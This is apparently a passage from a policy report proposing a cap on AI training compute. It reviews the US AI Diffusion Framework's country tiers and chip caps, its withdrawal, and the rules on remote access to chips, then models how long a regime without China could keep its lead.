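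The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, which could buy almost without restriction. Tier 3 was China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, which could expect to be refused licences. Every other country was in Tier 2 and faced a cap.

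BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Each Tier 2 country could import chips totalling 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, according to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know*, so the cap equalled about 50,000 H100s. The table converts the main limits into allowances, assuming the chips train all year at 40 per cent utilisation.

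| Limit for Tier 2 | H100 equivalents | Yearly training (allowances) |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 1,700 | 21 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | 625 |
| Country cap after an agreement with the US government | 100,000 | 1,250 |
| Approved company, by the end of 2025 | 100,000 | 1,250 |
| The same, by the end of 2026 | 270,000 | 3,375 |
| The same, by the end of 2027 | 320,000 | 4,000 |

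Approved companies had to meet strict security standards and reduce their dependence on Chinese suppliers. Each had a separate limit in each country, and its chips did not count towards that country's cap. BIS set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Companies from Tier 1 could get a broader approval to build data centres abroad if they kept at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in Tier 1 and put no more than 7 per cent in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

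These limits would have been far too loose to protect the example quota. By the end of 2027, one approved company in one Tier 2 country could have owned enough chips to match the training licensee A would do without any limit, or half the cap of 8,000. BIS wanted to keep frontier training in the United States and allied countries, not to limit how much training the world did.

The rule also exempted small orders from a country's cap, so thirty buyers could together import about as many chips in one year as the cap allowed in three. Less advanced chips such as NVIDIA's H20 did not count towards the cap either, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes. The rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless the developer had published them.

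Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", according to Defense One (2025). Other critics said it would push buyers towards Chinese chipmakers. Transformer found this unlikely at the time, because Chinese chips were worse and China could not make enough even for itself. None of the 50 leading AI clusters used them. Transformer considered the cost of the security requirements a more serious objection, but thought the requirements might be worth the money.

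Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, worried more about how Tier 2 governments would react. Poland and the Baltic states were capped despite being close US allies, and Malaysia and the Gulf states had based their AI plans on importing chips. He expected some of these countries to work together to build an independent, though less advanced, supply of AI technology, and to favour open models, which the controls on weights did not cover. He argued that telling a country it is unlikely to win is very different from telling it that it may not try. Rhodium Group added that the tiers divided the EU's internal market.

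Fixed caps also become stricter as frontier clusters grow. Harithas calculates that a country's cap would allow 50,000 H100s or about 13,200 of the newer GB300s. Either set of chips would provide the same computing power, so the country would fall further behind as the frontier advanced. An earlier draft of the rule implied that BIS expected the largest clusters to triple in size each year. At that rate, a fixed cap equal to half of a frontier cluster in 2025 would equal about an eighteenth of one in 2027. The draft would have let the country cap double over those two years, but the final rule kept it fixed.

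On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements applied, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it, as Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports. The Commerce Department later called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". The episode shows how strongly companies and friendly governments may resist national caps, but not whether such caps would work, because nobody ever had to obey the ones in the rule.

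### Chip exports and rented compute

American chip controls on China have already caused the kind of leakage a quota would have to prevent. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but apparently they could rent them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for chips fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where new data centres supplied computing power to Chinese customers.

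BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. It formally rescinds the diffusion framework and requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that supplies large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Exporters must check who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires licences for chips going to the four South-East Asian countries and Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter controls.

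The threshold is 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, which could do 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training in a year, just under a licensing threshold of 10^25. The TPP threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share work. A Chinese company could therefore rent 750 H100s from each of a hundred unconnected data centres and get about 940 allowances' worth of compute a year. It could not combine the data centres for one large run without crossing the TPP threshold, but it could use them separately to run experiments and generate synthetic data.

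A quota regime could use the same method against any unlicensed developer, whatever its nationality. Cloud providers in member countries would cap the training compute they rent to a company without a licence, and would report the company's total to a shared register so that it could not avoid the cap by splitting its orders among providers. The rule should also cover chips that customers already have. The American rule does this by requiring a new authorisation if a foreign data centre starts supplying restricted customers.

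Chip exports give the regime more leverage, because a country that wants new chips has a reason to accept conditions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an agreement under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. The United States already attaches other conditions to its exports. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that recent export licences required the United Arab Emirates to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home. The United States could instead require compliance with a compute cap.

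It would have to do so before it shipped the chips, because once they were installed it could threaten to stop selling replacements and spare parts but couldn't easily get the chips back. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes a plan to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced NVIDIA chips a year. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, one year's imports could do 6,250 allowances' worth of training annually, more than three quarters of the example cap.

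### Foreign models at the border

Since January 2026, EU importers of steel, cement, aluminium and some other goods have owed a levy on the carbon emissions from making them, less any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. The levy follows the price of allowances in the EU's own carbon market. Importers start buying the certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027. Under the timetable in the original law, free allowances for the same industries end by 2034. It is too early to measure how much leakage the levy prevents.

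A compute regime could similarly require a foreign developer to surrender allowances before selling a model to its residents. For a model trained with 8 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer would have to buy 800 allowances from licensees. It could not sell residents a model above the per-run ceiling at all. A licensee would then gain little by moving abroad if most of its customers stayed behind.

The foreign developer's figures would be hard to check, because its government might refuse to let inspectors in. The developer could also sell a small, compliant model inside the regime and train a much larger one for customers elsewhere. California has a similar problem with electricity. It makes importers surrender carbon allowances, which gives suppliers a reason to send it their cleanest power and sell the rest to other states. A border rule would not affect a government that wanted a model for its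 army, or a company that used its best model only for research. Customs officers also could not stop people from downloading published weights. The rule would protect licensees from unfair competition much better than it would protect anyone from a dangerous model.

Trade restrictions can also persuade outsiders to join. Some tuna boat owners avoided international catch limits by registering their boats in countries that had not accepted the limits. In 1996 the commission that manages Atlantic tuna recommended that its members stop importing bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama, where many of these boats were registered. Panama joined the commission in 1998, and members soon lifted the ban on its fish.

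An outsider will be more willing to join if it receives a quota. Suppose a foreign company, F, uses 1,000 allowances' worth of compute a year. If its country joins and F accepts the same one-fifth cut as the others, the cap rises from 8,000 to 8,800, no existing licensee loses anything, and total training falls by another 200. This partly answers Harithas's objection, since F's country may compete on the same terms as everyone else. To avoid another race to raise baselines, the regime should base F's quota on its use before it announced the offer.

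### Whether a regime could work without China

A regime that included the United States and its allies would control most of the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Supporters of going ahead without China can also point out that Chinese developers have benefited from following American ones. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, and it performed about as well. Egan writes that many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, perhaps by training on o1's outputs. If so, slowing American developers would also slow the companies following them, at least until those companies caught up.

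The opposing case depends on China's ability to make its own chips. Rhodium Group found in early 2025 that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make fairly advanced processors with older equipment. It cited a press report that the share of working chips on SMIC's line for Huawei's AI processors had risen from 20 to 40 per cent in a year. The Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies service machines in Chinese factories, and Huawei had stockpiled foreign memory chips before the United States restricted them. Egan estimates that China's state chip fund has close to $100 billion.

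Estimates of the resulting supply vary widely. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip in 2026. That chip is roughly four fifths as fast as an H100, so a year's production could do about 6,000 allowances' worth of training annually at the same utilisation. A shortage of memory could have kept production below that plan. But if Huawei came close, chips that no export rule could restrict would supply about as much compute as the example cap allows.

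China also has less reason to restrain itself if the regime exists partly to keep it behind. Offering it imported chips in return for accepting a quota might change that, but the offer loses value as Chinese chips improve, so the United States would do better to make it early. China might take the chips and later leave the regime, which is a reason to deliver them in stages and only to sites that inspectors can visit.

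On this evidence, a regime without China could last for some time but not indefinitely. How long depends on the size of its members' lead and how quickly the cap erodes it.

### How much slack the cap needs

Let L be the members' lead, measured as their effective compute divided by that of the strongest outsider. If the members' effective compute grows by a factor of r a year and the outsider's by h, the outsider catches up after

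t = ln L / ln(h/r)

years, provided that h is greater than r. A developer nine months behind a frontier that grows twelvefold a year has about 6.6 times less effective compute. Nine months is the middle of Amodei's range of six to twelve for the American lead over China. Defense One quotes a White House official who put it at six to 18 months in January 2025.

The table shows how long this lead would last if methods improved threefold a year on both sides. It leaves out the initial cut of one fifth, which would shorten the times slightly.

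| Path of the cap | Outsider's hardware stays the same | Outsider's hardware doubles each year | Outsider's hardware grows 4.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a third a year (r = 2) | 4.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
| Stays fixed (r = 3) | Lead remains | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |
| Doubles each year (r = 6) | Lead grows | Lead remains | 2.6 years |

If the regime wants to keep the same lead indefinitely, its cap must grow as fast as the outsider's hardware. A regime willing to use up part of its lead can set a stricter cap. Suppose the members want at least twice the outsider's effective compute after three years. If the outsider's hardware doesn't grow, the cap can fall by about a third a year, to roughly 2,400 allowances at the end of that period. If the outsider's hardware doubles every year, the cap has to rise to about 19,500 over the same period.

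Limiting chips outside the regime therefore also improves safety by allowing a stricter cap inside it. Without such limits, a regulator would have to choose between holding back dangerous capabilities and keeping its own developers ahead, and governments would probably choose the latter.

These figures assume that outsiders improve their methods as fast as members do. Outsiders might improve more slowly without American models to copy, or faster if they respond to chip shortages by finding more efficient methods. The law could let the regulator raise the cap when an outsider comes within, say, three months of the frontier. Licensees would then have a reason to exaggerate foreign advances, so the regulator should base its decision on independent tests of foreign models and intelligence about chip supplies.
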